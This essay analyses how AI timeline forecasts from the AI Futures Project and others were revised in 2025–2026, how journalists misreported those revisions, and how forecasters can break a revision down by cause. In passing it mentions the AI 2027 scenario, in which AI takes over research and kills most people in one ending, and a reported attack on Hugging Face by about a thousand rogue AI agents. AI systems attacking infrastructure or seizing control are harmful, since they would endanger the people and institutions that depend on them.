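In April 2025 the project's models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. Lifland's own forecast was 2030, partly because he allowed for the models being flawed or incomplete, so the later correction to his published date was smaller. Forecasters who publish their model's output unchanged will have to revise their forecast every time they find a bug.

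Even a model without bugs can depend heavily on one uncertain figure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, introduced a simple way to forecast an Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It starts from the uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

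months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, with the uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, so a judgement about whose opinion to trust can move a published date by half a year.

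### Changed definitions and conditions

Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 for several reasons. One was a lower bar for what counts as transformative, because an AI that automated AI research might be enough to lead to the rest of the transformation. Part of the ten-year change therefore came from a new definition. Cotra said so at the time, but anyone who sees only the dates would think they were successive forecasts of the same event.

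The AI Impacts surveys show how much wording can matter. AI Impacts asked researchers two similar-sounding questions, one about when machines would be able to do every task and the other about when they would be able to take over every occupation. In 2023 the median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. That 69-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the date for tasks had moved since 2022.

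The AI Futures Project has also changed the milestone in its headlines. It emphasised the Automated Coder in April and August 2026, then in November the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Kokotajlo's April median for the coder was mid-2028, and in November the team expected the researcher in 2027. The researcher is the harder milestone, so a reader who confused the two would underestimate the revision.

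A change in a forecast's conditions is harder to notice. Until August 2026, the project had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen, including any government action to slow AI down, or only what was technically possible. Its supplementary material implied the first, but the team had hardly thought about the question, and some members were explicitly assuming the second. The team then decided to make all its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

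In an invented example, a forecaster thinks AGI by 2032 is 60% likely if nobody slows AI down and 20% likely if somebody does, and gives a slowdown a 25% chance. The overall forecast is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50%. If the forecaster switches to publishing the forecast that assumes no slowdown, the published figure rises to 60% even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. The project's August dates were slightly earlier than its April ones. Some members had already been forecasting on the new condition, so the switch probably affected forecasters differently.

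The decision was sensible, because a government considering whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. But if governments do intervene, nobody will be able to check the forecast, just as nobody could check Ferguson's forecast of 510,000 deaths.

### Peers and the passing of time

Forecasters also influence each other's forecasts. In 2024, Lifland moved his AGI forecast from 2038 to 2035. He attributes the change at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, and says he has forgotten the other reasons. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague had been developing. That August, after a conversation with Greenblatt, he gave a forecast of the end of 2029.

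Deferring to well-informed people is reasonable, since they may have noticed something. But it is a problem for users who judge a forecast by how many forecasters agree. In the summer of 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all gave later dates. An official might have taken this for three independent findings, when much of it was based on the same evidence, shared among people who talk to each other.

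An unchanged date can also mislead as time passes. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Going by the earlier vaccine and invention examples, two years of waiting alone should have moved it one to two years later. By keeping it at 2027, Kokotajlo was in effect forecasting faster progress than before.

In 2025, by contrast, waiting explains only part of the change. Kokotajlo's median date slipped by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026, and the Metaculus date slipped by two years and four months over roughly the same period. By the same reckoning, a year of waiting accounts for six to twelve months of each slip.

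### The swing of 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. They could solve mathematics and programming problems that earlier models could not. Company leaders began to speak of AGI within a few years, and many forecasters shortened their timelines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) set out a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

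The AI 2027 scenario was already faster than its authors' median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the authors, explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then, many readers had taken the year in the title as the forecast.

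Opinion shifted towards slower AI progress in the second half of 2025, and 80,000 Hours gives several reasons. People had hoped that training models on problems with checkable answers would also make them good at messier work, such as organising an event, but that mostly didn't happen. More than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, which costs more every time someone asks a question. AI also seemed more impressive in demonstrations than useful at work, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, disappointed the public.

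Measured progress had not slowed, though. Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one index of capability, which rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. GPT-5 fit that faster trend. The pessimists predicted that the faster pace could not last, a reasonable worry at the time, but they were wrong for at least the following year.

The mood changed again within weeks. In late November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which could carry out substantial programming projects with little supervision. Revenue grew rapidly, and METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than either had expected.

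In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) described the January episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast about longer timelines as perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. By July his expected dates had moved about a year earlier. He also partly withdrew one of the January arguments, because Redwood Research had found that the cost of having an AI complete a task had stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person, even as the tasks grew longer. Some of the evidence behind the longer timelines of 2025 was therefore mistaken as well as outdated.

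Wiblin sorted the year's news by whether it had surprised him. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected, so he shortened his timeline. The doubling of the time horizon was impressive but expected, so it didn't change his timeline. AI's continuing failures at running shops and cafés were slight evidence for a longer one. He points out that how far people should revise their forecasts depends on what they had predicted. After an ordinary year, someone who began 2025 with a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 had reason to lower it, while someone who began with 5% might have had reason to raise it.

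### The revisions of November 2026

In mid-August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had hardly changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. Three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder had given Kokotajlo roughly the same answer, although the team acknowledged that it might have unintentionally chosen estimates that confirmed what it already believed. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's new Astra model had affected the forecast, the team said no, with the sound explanation that it already expected a series of ever more powerful models.

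Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported findings that the team had not expected. After 11 weeks of work with access to internal data and about 15 employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

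Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of that large a speedup by November had been less than 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now every member of the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

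Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress could matter so much. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves through more computing power and better methods, so for AI to double the overall pace by helping with methods alone, methods must improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of the work done, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls.

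The evidence for this calculation is weaker than the size of the revisions suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside forecasters were revising their forecasts based on findings they could not examine.

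Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Within weeks, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people had updated too quickly. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation for faster progress, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would naturally give them more computing power for experiments. By one model, doubling the growth in that power would by itself speed up progress 1.24 times.

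Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure probably understates the total speed-up from AI, because OpenAI asked about swapping its newest models for GPT-5.2, and the answers leave out the help GPT-5.2 already gave. The answers also come from a different company.

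His other main objection is that METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, and many people with long timelines already accepted that it might. They doubt that an AI which excels at AI research would soon master everything else, and METR's findings give them little reason to change their minds about that. The findings support an earlier date for the Superhuman AI Researcher much better than one for TED-AI.

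In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between these. He thinks the revisions went in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries some people are overreacting, but he also thinks many of the updates were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months.

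### How capability forecasts did

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Some of the forecasts came from superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
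| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
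| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Things they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Todd was more optimistic than most other forecasters about the two tests, but both results still far exceeded his forecasts. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

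The six errors share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than six independent errors would be. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate. Todd says he often forecast something halfway between the two. That was defensible if both were equally likely, but it was bound to be wrong whichever happened. He also misread how scores rise on tests, where going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who makes that mistake early on will be badly surprised later, even if the underlying pace never changes.

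The finding that most people expected too little is firm for revenue, but for test scores it depends more on whom one asks and when. In December 2024 Cotra registered forecasts for the end of 2025. Cotra later scored them in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence as somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue. 80,000 Hours describes a similar result for a group of forecasters who expected fast progress. Their predictions of test scores for 2025 were right on average, but they expected annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the true figure was about $30 billion.

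Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. A minister who heard only that everyone had underestimated AI could easily draw the wrong conclusion about jobs.

In 2026 Cotra revised a capability forecast without changing the timeline. On 14 January Cotra's median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), published in Planned Obsolescence, raised the end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

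In the same post, Cotra kept her forecast of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. Other forecasters had suggested that this was too high, and the new result made it seem about right again. Research also takes judgement and creativity, which the software tasks hardly test. The two forecasts were consistent, although someone who read only a headline about the first might assume that the second had changed too.

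### How far the pattern can be judged

Some of the record looks like slow updating. Lifland's median fell five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by a total of 29 years. At first he discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI tend to be biased towards them. If he gave up that assumption too gradually, we would expect a run of revisions in the same direction. Mowshowitz's complaint about overdue updates fits this explanation. But the run could also be chance. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction 1 time in 16, and Lifland's series is well known partly because it moved so far.

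The reversals of 2025 and 2026 look more like overreaction. 80,000 Hours thought that opinion had overshot in both directions and that mood had changed more than the technology. But even a large swing in a probability can be consistent with sound updating. In January 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI before 2028 at around 50%. Suppose that his estimate fell to 10% a year later and was back at 50% in November 2026, the middle of his team's range. The squared changes add up to 0.32. The average for a sound forecast that starts at 50% is 0.25, and the total would have to reach about 1.3 to reject sound updating.

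Before the team's forecast jumped in November, its model had given a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 times. If that figure was right, and a report like METR's was ten times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one, the report would raise the chance to only 29%. If the report was fifty times as likely, the chance would rise to 68%. A forecaster who had trusted the model should therefore have doubted METR's estimate as well as the model. The team had other reasons to suspect its model, and it also used several simpler methods that mostly pointed to late 2027 or mid-2028. The revision is therefore defensible, but the team published it quickly, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors, and had little time to test it.

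Better evidence would come from many forecasters who each published, at regular intervals, the probability of the same milestone by the same fixed date and under the same condition. The existing series mix milestones and report mostly medians, which make it hard to test whether forecasts were revised soundly. The forecasters also influence one another, so a dozen series may contain little more information than two or three.

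The November 2026 forecast is easier to test than its predecessors because the whole team said that, if nobody slows AI down, a company will likely have a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised that figure to about 75% in July as more data came in.

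## How the press and officials received revised AI forecasts

Most people outside the field hear about revised AI forecasts from the news, and the best-documented case is the revision that followed *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project published the scenario on 3 April 2025 and wanted a wide audience for it. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland explains that people find a story more pressing and real than an abstract argument. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. That May, Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview about the AI race with China, and he had read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

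In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and were now a bit longer still. On 31 December the team released a new forecasting model. Six days later, The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) brought the revision to a mass audience.

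The business magazine Inc ran *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which reported that the authors were going back on their predictions. The Daily Mirror offered to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", but the new forecast gave no date for the end of humanity. The Guardian mentioned this late in its article, which also appeared in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

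### The reporting errors

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a list of mistakes in the coverage by the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror:

| Error | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the team had been confident of a 2027 date | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with a newer figure based on medians | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
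| Presenting Lifland's settings in the new model as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

Inc opened its story with the false claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI comes close to automating all programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than the best humans at every mental task, about a year later. It kills most people in only one of the two endings, in 2030. The Guardian was more careful, and readers who got far enough into its article had reason to doubt the headline. The article mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quoted Kokotajlo as saying he already had a later date in mind when the scenario was published.

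The second error was worse than confusing the mode with the median, because the new figure was often neither. The model's website showed the date produced by setting every input to its median, which can differ a good deal from the median date. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, so setting both to their medians gives a total of two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year, and the median for the whole project is six years. Few journalists on a deadline would suspect that a figure labelled as a forecast could differ from the median in this way.

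The third error came from the same website. At launch, it displayed by default the results of the settings chosen by Lifland, who expected AI to arrive later than Kokotajlo did. A note at the top left of the page identified the settings as Lifland's. The Guardian reported 2034 as the new date for superintelligence in an article about Kokotajlo, and the figure probably came from this default display. Inc attributed 2034 to Kokotajlo, so it seems to have made the same error, although the team did not list Inc under it.

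Together these mistakes made the revision look much larger than it was. Readers of Inc saw a seven-year delay, from 2027 to 2034. Since publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's had moved by about three and a half.

The mistakes also spread to later coverage. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said that 2027 had been only a "central estimate" in April 2025. This was more favorable to the team than Inc's version but still wrong, because a central estimate normally means a median or an average, and Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028.

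The Guardian also told its readers little about why the forecast had changed. It quoted Malcolm Murray, an expert in AI risk management, who said that many people had moved their timelines later as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. This was a reasonable account of the general mood, but part of the team's own revision came from correcting and rebuilding its model. A reader of the article would have attributed the whole revision to slow progress.

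### The team's share of the blame

The team said that comparing its old modes with its new medians was "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had also heard from people besides the journalists who could not work out how its views had changed. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website.

The title did more damage than the website. Its year, 2027, was earlier than either main forecaster's median, and the introduction described the scenario as the team's "best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. Readers who combined the two would conclude that the team's best guess was 2027. The launch post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the scenario itself had no explanatory note until more than seven months after publication.

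After Kokotajlo's median moved later, the team could have moved the story to 2028 or 2029, but Lifland told AXRP that this would have taken a lot of work. The team could easily have adjusted the figures for computing power, but not the order and pace of events. It did less to avoid seeming overconfident about the timing than about the ending. Lifland said the team wrote a second, happier ending partly because readers of a single ending might have thought the team was more confident than it was.

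Lifland has since told a critic that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at launch, or taken the time to push the scenario back. Kokotajlo's first two choices of title both contained the year 2027, and he now thinks that only his third, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been an improvement. I would go further than either of them, because a date in a forecast's title is the one number most people will remember, and footnotes can't change that.

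### Krishnan and Marcus

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had dismissed the scenario as "a work of fiction" when it came out. After Kokotajlo conceded that progress was slower, Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that American policy rested on "an idea that was never grounded in a sound analysis of AI". He complained that the White House took its cues from podcasts that had promoted the scenario and refused to let him rebut it. He also repeated an earlier charge that such work serves as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is near.

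According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt that he had been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus is a critic, and the account supports his argument. If the account is accurate, this looks like the clearest case of an official losing trust in AI forecasters because of a revision. But Krishnan had rejected the idea of imminent AGI months earlier, writing on X soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 that the notion had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". The revision can therefore hardly have formed his opinion of the forecasters, though it may have confirmed it.

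Marcus's claim about policy is also hard to sustain. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in late 2022, more than two years before *AI 2027*, so the policy of competing with China over AI did not start with the scenario. Vance responded unenthusiastically to the danger it described, saying in an interview that he did not know whether the country could pause AI development, because China might carry on. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique that quotes the interview, concludes that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed completely. The scenario may have made officials more worried about losing a race, as Marcus complains, but Vance could have picked up that worry in many other places.

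Marcus is right that some podcasts gave the scenario a friendly hearing, but at least one also aired dissent. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) describes how Dwarkesh Patel, whose show Marcus names, launched the scenario in April and interviewed the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in October. Karpathy complained of "over-prediction" in the industry and expected useful agents to take about a decade.

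Marcus was half right about the revision. Kokotajlo's median was about 2030, so it was fair to say he doubted that AGI would arrive in the 2020s. But Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". The revision did not support that claim, because the term had more than three years to run and a median of 2030 leaves a good deal of probability for earlier years. Marcus himself had written in his original critique that there was "probably some very small probability" that events would go as the scenario described.

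### What David Sacks was responding to

In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His argument was about how AI models had developed, not about a revised forecast. Accounts of this backlash sometimes include his post, though it came out three months before Kokotajlo's remark about slower progress.

*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) lists David Sacks's reasons for disagreeing with the pessimists. He said they had assumed that one model would suddenly improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He added that free, openly available models offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost, that startups were finding work in adapting general models to particular jobs, and that people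 still had to set the models' goals, prompt them and check the results. In his post, as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, he acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

In the terms used for weather forecasts, Sacks accused the pessimists of inaccuracy, while Krishnan and Marcus also objected to inconsistency. A forecaster can answer a charge of inaccuracy by showing what the forecast predicted and for when. *AI 2027* predicted runaway improvement in 2027, so its absence in August 2025 did not show that the forecast was wrong. For mid-2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted AI agents that were impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. They also imagined the leading company's rivals as three to nine months behind, so close competition between models was roughly what readers of the scenario should have expected by then. Sacks's post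 may still have been a fair reply to other pessimists, since he was attacking a general outlook rather than one document.

No survey or experiment seems to have measured trust in AI forecasters before and after a revision. The evidence consists of public statements, and the people who made the most prominent ones already had a position. It leaves out officials who stopped reading the forecasts, or kept using them, without saying so publicly. Vance's view of the later dates is unknown.

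### The charge of crying wolf

People complained that AI pessimists cry wolf even before *AI 2027* was published. While moderating a panel of AI experts in 2024, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount the warnings "because systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

A critic could object to how a group revises its forecasts without claiming that any particular forecast was wrong. On this view, the group predicts a catastrophe for a near date, which gets it newspaper coverage and a place on the vice president's reading list. The group then moves the date before it arrives, so nobody can mark the forecast wrong. The new date is also only a few years off, so it can attract attention too. Officials who acted on the first warning have used up time and political capital, and they will be slower to act on the next one, which might be right. Other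 people who warn about AI also lose credibility, though they had no say in the forecast.

The group's own figures give this some support. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was a little over three years away in April 2025 and, after one revision in each direction, was again a little over three years away in April 2026. A forecaster can have good reason to keep predicting the same wait, for example when an invention has the same small chance of appearing each year, but an official can't easily tell such a forecaster from one who always says "three years".

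The team did always give a range, as its defenders usually reply, and it called the scenario "one of many possible futures". This is a good defence of the forecast's honesty but a weaker one of its presentation, because a group that wants the attention a single year brings has little reason to complain when people remember that year. A very wide range also makes it harder to answer the critic's point about scoring the forecast, since almost no outcome would fall outside the range.

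Kokotajlo's revisions are evidence against the charge that he depends on alarm. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the wait until his median date grew from a little over three years to nearly five. A forecaster who depended on alarm would have delayed the date just enough to keep it frightening. Kokotajlo moved it further than that, which did his reputation some harm. A few months later he moved it back towards 2027, which he would have had no reason to do if he had only been trying to avoid being proved wrong when that year arrived.

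The scenario also makes many dated predictions that people can check without waiting for AGI. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the latest of them. They thought the section on early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next section seemed wrong, because they had predicted that China would combine its AI projects into a national effort, and there was no sign of that. Their biggest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they used. The forecasters graded themselves, so an outsider should check the grades, but a group trying to hide its errors would not publish them.

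Kokotajlo's earlier record does not fit the charge of alarmism well either. In 2021 he published predictions for the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's examples of his mistakes include two events that happened sooner than he predicted. He expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. Alexander, who chose the examples, is sympathetic to Kokotajlo, but a habitual alarmist would more often have predicted events too early.

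Another reply is that the later date is still soon. Even Marcus has put AGI about 8 to 15 years away, no longer than a large power station can take to plan and build. Whether this reply works depends on the decision. An official setting up an agency to inspect AI companies should do much the same whether the median forecast is 2028 or 2030. But one deciding whether to call emergency talks this year needs to know the chance of AGI in the next two or three years, which the 2025 revision had lowered.

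Then in 2026 the forecast timelines became shorter again, so the January headlines were soon out of date. This weakens the claim that the fears had been disproved, but it does not show that the original forecast was right, because only events can do that. Much of the case for the shorter November timelines came from METR's work at Anthropic, which is more persuasive to a doubter than the group's own model would be.

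### Whether the shorter forecasts got as much attention

The press and officials at first took little notice of the AI Futures Project's revision of 2 April 2026, which moved its medians about a year and a half earlier under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Coverage seems to have been confined to small websites. Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* appeared on a site that labelled the article as AI-generated and showed eight views after three hours. Another small site published *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). A larger outlet may have reported the revision, but it drew nothing like the run of national headlines in January.

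Both small sites reported the size of the revision correctly, perhaps because this time the group had put the old and new medians in the same sentence.

The AI Futures Project's own followers stayed interested. On its blog, the April update got 165 likes, compared with 188 for the December model that had set off the January stories and 65 for the January correction. Likes are a crude measure, but they suggest that the difference in coverage came from editors. An expert taking back a doomsday prediction is easier to write a headline about than a quarterly update on automated programming. The January change also looked like a delay of several years, partly because of the errors, so newspapers had more to report.

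Even when the group returned to the news, the subject was different. In July, Axios covered *AI 2040*, the group's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world could prepare. *AI 2040* describes what the group wants governments to do, but someone who compared only the titles of *AI 2040* and *AI 2027* would think the group's forecast had slipped by thirteen years.

Some officials still wanted to hear from Kokotajlo. On 30 September he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley and said there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. His opening statement (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) did not mention that his dates had moved later and then earlier. The invitation shows little more than that the revisions had not made him unwelcome in Congress. About a thousand AI agents had recently attacked Hugging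 Face, a company that hosts AI models, and his testimony dwelt on that attack. The senators may have wanted a witness on rogue AI and cared little about his forecasting record.

By November the shorter forecasts had reached the wider press. Five days after the AI Futures Project revised its forecast that month, the military news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The rest of the headline reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year. Like the Guardian's headline in January, it led with experts changing their minds, although the line beneath it cited AI speeding up research as a reason.

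## How to explain why a forecast changed

Forecasters can show how far a forecast has moved by giving the old and new figures together, but explaining why it moved is harder. A single revision may combine new data, a corrected mistake, a changed definition and a revised judgment about something nobody can measure. A minister who hears only that a date is now two years earlier cannot tell whether the world has changed or the forecaster made a mistake last time. Forecasters can show which it was with a revision breakdown, which divides the total change among its causes.

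### Dividing a change among its causes

In this invented example, a port authority forecast last year that its container terminal would be full in 2035, and now forecasts 2033. Between the two forecasts, traffic grew faster than expected, and the forecasters discovered that their model had counted some containers twice, which made the terminal look fuller than it was.

Forecasters should first put the old forecast into the same measure as the new one. If 2035 was a median date, the new date must also be a median, with the same definition of "full" and the same assumptions, such as whether a rival port opens. Both dates should also follow the same convention. When the AI Futures Project collected its forecasters' old statements, it generally counted "2030" as the middle of 2030, because it had no record of when in the year they meant. Someone who compared that with a date counted from 1 January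 would report a half-year revision even if the forecast hadn't changed. If waiting alone would have moved the old date, as in the earlier vaccine example, the breakdown should list that drift separately.

The forecasters then change one input at a time and record each result:

| Traffic data | Model | Terminal full in |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2035 |
| New | Old | 2032 |
| Old | Corrected | 2037 |
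| New | Corrected | 2033 |

If forecasters add the new data first, the date moves from 2035 to 2032, and correcting the model then moves it to 2033, so the data account for −3 years and the correction for +1. If they correct the model first, the date moves from 2035 to 2037, and the new data then move it to 2033, so the data account for −4 years and the correction for +2. Both breakdowns are arithmetically correct and add up to −2 years.

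The order matters because the two causes interact. Faster traffic growth shortens the wait by about a third, so it takes more years off a longer wait. Counting from 2026, the new data cut the wait from nine years to six under the old model, and from 11 years to about seven under the corrected one.

One fair solution is to average each cause's effect across the two orders, which gives −3.5 years for the data and +1.5 for the correction. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It works for any number of causes, but each added cause doubles the number of model runs. With six causes, averaging over all 720 possible orders takes 64 runs.

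The drawback is that no run of the model produced a change of −3.5 years, so the forecasters should also publish the four dates. They could also report the effect of each cause alone, −3 and +2 years, with a separate −1 for the interaction. This breakdown is accurate but hard to explain to a board.

Forecasters can also use a single fixed order, provided they choose it before they see the results. Otherwise, a port authority embarrassed by its double counting would be tempted to put in the data first, because the correction then appears to account for one year instead of two.

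Judgement accounts for any part of the change that the model doesn't explain. Suppose the forecasters publish 2034 instead of the model's 2033 because a shipping line has hinted that it may leave. If they published the model's date last year, judgement has added a year since then. If last year's published date was also a year later than the model's, judgement still affects the forecast but didn't contribute to the change.

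A forecaster's judgement can move a forecast far from the model's output. In January 2026, Lifland's published median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's, while his median for AI that matches top experts was a year and a half earlier. He explained the second adjustment by saying that the model ignored the effects of AI on hardware research and on the wider economy.

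### A rate forecast that changed direction

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, forecasts its own interest rate four times a year and publishes a breakdown of each change. In December 2025, it expected to cut the rate once or twice in 2026 (Norges Bank, 2025). In March 2026, it expected instead to raise the rate to between 4.25% and 4.5% by the end of the year (Norges Bank, 2026).

The bank's economists first work out what would happen if they kept the old rate forecast. In March they found that this would leave inflation higher than they had projected in December, through to the end of the forecast. For most people, this exercise probably explains the change better than the full breakdown that follows.

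For the full breakdown, the economists let their model choose a new path for the rate and divide the change using a formula called GEORG, a Norwegian acronym that roughly means "fairly simple optimal rule". Leaving out a term for past departures from the rule, which fades over time, the formula is:

rate = 0.74 × (last quarter's rate) + 0.26 × X

X = 1.17 × inflation + 1.27 × output + 1.25 × labour costs + 0.13 × exchange rate + 0.25 × foreign rates − money market spread

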